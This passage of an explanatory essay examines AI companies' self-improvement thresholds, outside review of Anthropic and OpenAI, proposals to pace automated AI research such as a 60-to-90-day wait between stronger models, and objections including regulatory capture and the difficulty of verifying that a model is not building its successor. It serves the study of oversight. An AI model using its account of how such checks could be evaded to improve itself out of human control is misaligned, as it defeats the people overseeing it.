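Each company decides whether it has met its own threshold. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, an online critique, points out that outside bodies tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for dangerous skill in biology and hacking, but that the company listed no outside evaluator for self-improvement. It also criticizes OpenAI for not defining what makes an AI researcher "superhuman", or which safeguards would be good enough at the Critical level. Leaving the safeguards undefined makes the promise to halt stricter on paper, because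 development could not resume until OpenAI had defined them, but it also lets the company decide how easy it will be to resume.

Anthropic has gone further in allowing outside review. Its policy requires one whenever a heavily redacted risk report covers a model over the research threshold. The reviewers must have no financial interest in the company. They see a nearly complete report, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within about 30 days. But the rule applies to models that Anthropic concludes are over the threshold, while the November declaration concerned expected models and an overall trend. Anthropic could therefore meet the threshold as a company for some time before the rule applied to any particular model.

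Companies can also revise their thresholds, as Anthropic did between its February and August risk reports for automated research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects laboratories to rewrite or ignore a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to act if a model is obviously dangerous but technically below it. He would prefer them to honour thresholds even when a crossing seems not to count, because a commitment that binds only when the company agrees with it adds little to the company's judgement.

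Frequent revision is sometimes reasonable. A threshold written before anyone had seen the models it covers may measure the wrong thing. METR's criticism in May was a good reason to look beyond full automation. A fair procedure would let companies revise a threshold for future models while applying the old version to any model that was already close to it.

### Proposals to slow the loop

In June 2026, Anthropic argued that the world should keep open the option to slow or pause the development of the most advanced AI, as Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns Claude AI is building itself faster than expected* reports. In an open letter on 28 July, *Pacing the Frontier*, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Governments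 that summer had no reliable way to measure the pace of research in a company, let alone control it.

In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed legislation for the leading laboratories. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block dangerous training runs. A company with a much stronger model would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

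The wait is the part that targets a seed AI most directly. Ordinary rules about releasing a model don't stop its developer from using it internally, where the loop runs. A fixed wait would also slow a fast loop proportionally more than a slow one. Adding three months to a nine-month generation lengthens the cycle by a third, while adding three months to a one-month generation makes it four times as long.

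In the growth model with *r* = 2 and a first doubling of 12 months, software quality doubles ten times in about 40 months. If every doubling counted as a much stronger model, and research stopped for three months between doublings, the same ten would take about 67 months. More importantly, the stops would limit progress to about four doublings a year, so it could no longer speed up without limit. The real effect would be smaller, since the older model and the staff would keep working during each stop.

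METR's assessment of Anthropic also took roughly ninety days. But METR was measuring speed, and researchers do not yet know how to establish that a model's values will survive in its successors, however long they have. A waiting period is useful to the extent that people can find problems during it and are willing to extend it if they do.

Lawmakers would have to define "much stronger", which raises the same difficulties as thresholds. A company could train seven models in a row, each 10 percent better than the last, and nearly double its models' ability (1.1 to the power of 7 is 1.95) without making a large jump. To prevent this, the law could compare each model with the last one that went through a waiting period.

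The British government has proposed a broader agreement. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, published by the UK Prime Minister's Office on 30 November, Andy Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI might soon start improving itself without human direction. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China, to seek a "Manchester Compact". This would cover human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI.

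The compact has the right members, since a rule that bound only American companies would leave out their main foreign rivals. As announced, though, it sets out principles and does not limit the speed of development. "Human control" could mean that people understand and approve each important change to a model, or only that somebody can switch it off. A company whose staff approved code they no longer understood could claim to satisfy the weaker meaning. Checking what governments mean by control may therefore matter more than getting them all to sign.

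### The objections

*AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026) reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry's leaders shape its rules to protect themselves from competition. The leading AI companies do have some reason to want such rules. Large companies can afford evaluators, tests and months of delay more easily than a newcomer can, and a company that has just pulled ahead might welcome a law that lets the government block its competitors' training runs.

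The charge fits the wait itself less well, because the wait falls on whichever company has the strongest new model, and its competitors can catch up in the meantime. Legislators could also limit the rules to the few companies able to build such models. The same Axios report says that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk had supported Amodei's call in September. An agreement among rivals to slow down looks like a cartel to critics, but supporters would expect one if each company feared the race and could not drop out by itself. The companies' motives do not determine whether the rules would work, and a legislature can adopt a good rule without letting them write it.

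Anthropic's own conduct gives critics a stronger argument. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic will accept evaluators inside the company unilaterally but will adopt the other measures only if the whole industry does. He adds that "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, is the core of Anthropic's business plan, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. An investor who believed this would have reason to oppose any slowdown that applied to Anthropic alone. Anthropic can consistently want the industry to slow down while it keeps competing, but the warnings will then have little effect until someone can bind every competitor.

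An agreement to slow down AI development requires verification, which is especially hard for a seed AI. Inspectors might notice a large training run from the chips and electricity it uses. They would find it much harder to tell whether a company was using a new model to design the next one, because the model could do that work on the same chips that serve customers, and the two uses look much alike from outside the building.

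Companies would also gain more by cheating as research got faster, so a rule that rivals respected at the start might fail when it was most needed. Suppose each generation takes three months of work and the law adds a three-month wait. A company that obeys can produce two generations a year, while one that cheats can produce four. If AI later cuts the work to one month, the company that obeys can produce three a year and the one that cheats can produce twelve.

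Evaluators with access to a company's logs could detect much of this, but they would have to see how its researchers work, which is the information its rivals most want. According to Brinsa, Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that redacting such details had made METR's work harder to check. If the companies are in one country, its government could receive the evidence in confidence, and Mowshowitz urges Congress to subpoena METR's full report. The United States and China would not readily give each other's inspectors such access. They would need a way to prove that a model was not working on its successor without revealing what it was doing instead, and nobody has yet demonstrated one at the scale of a large data centre.
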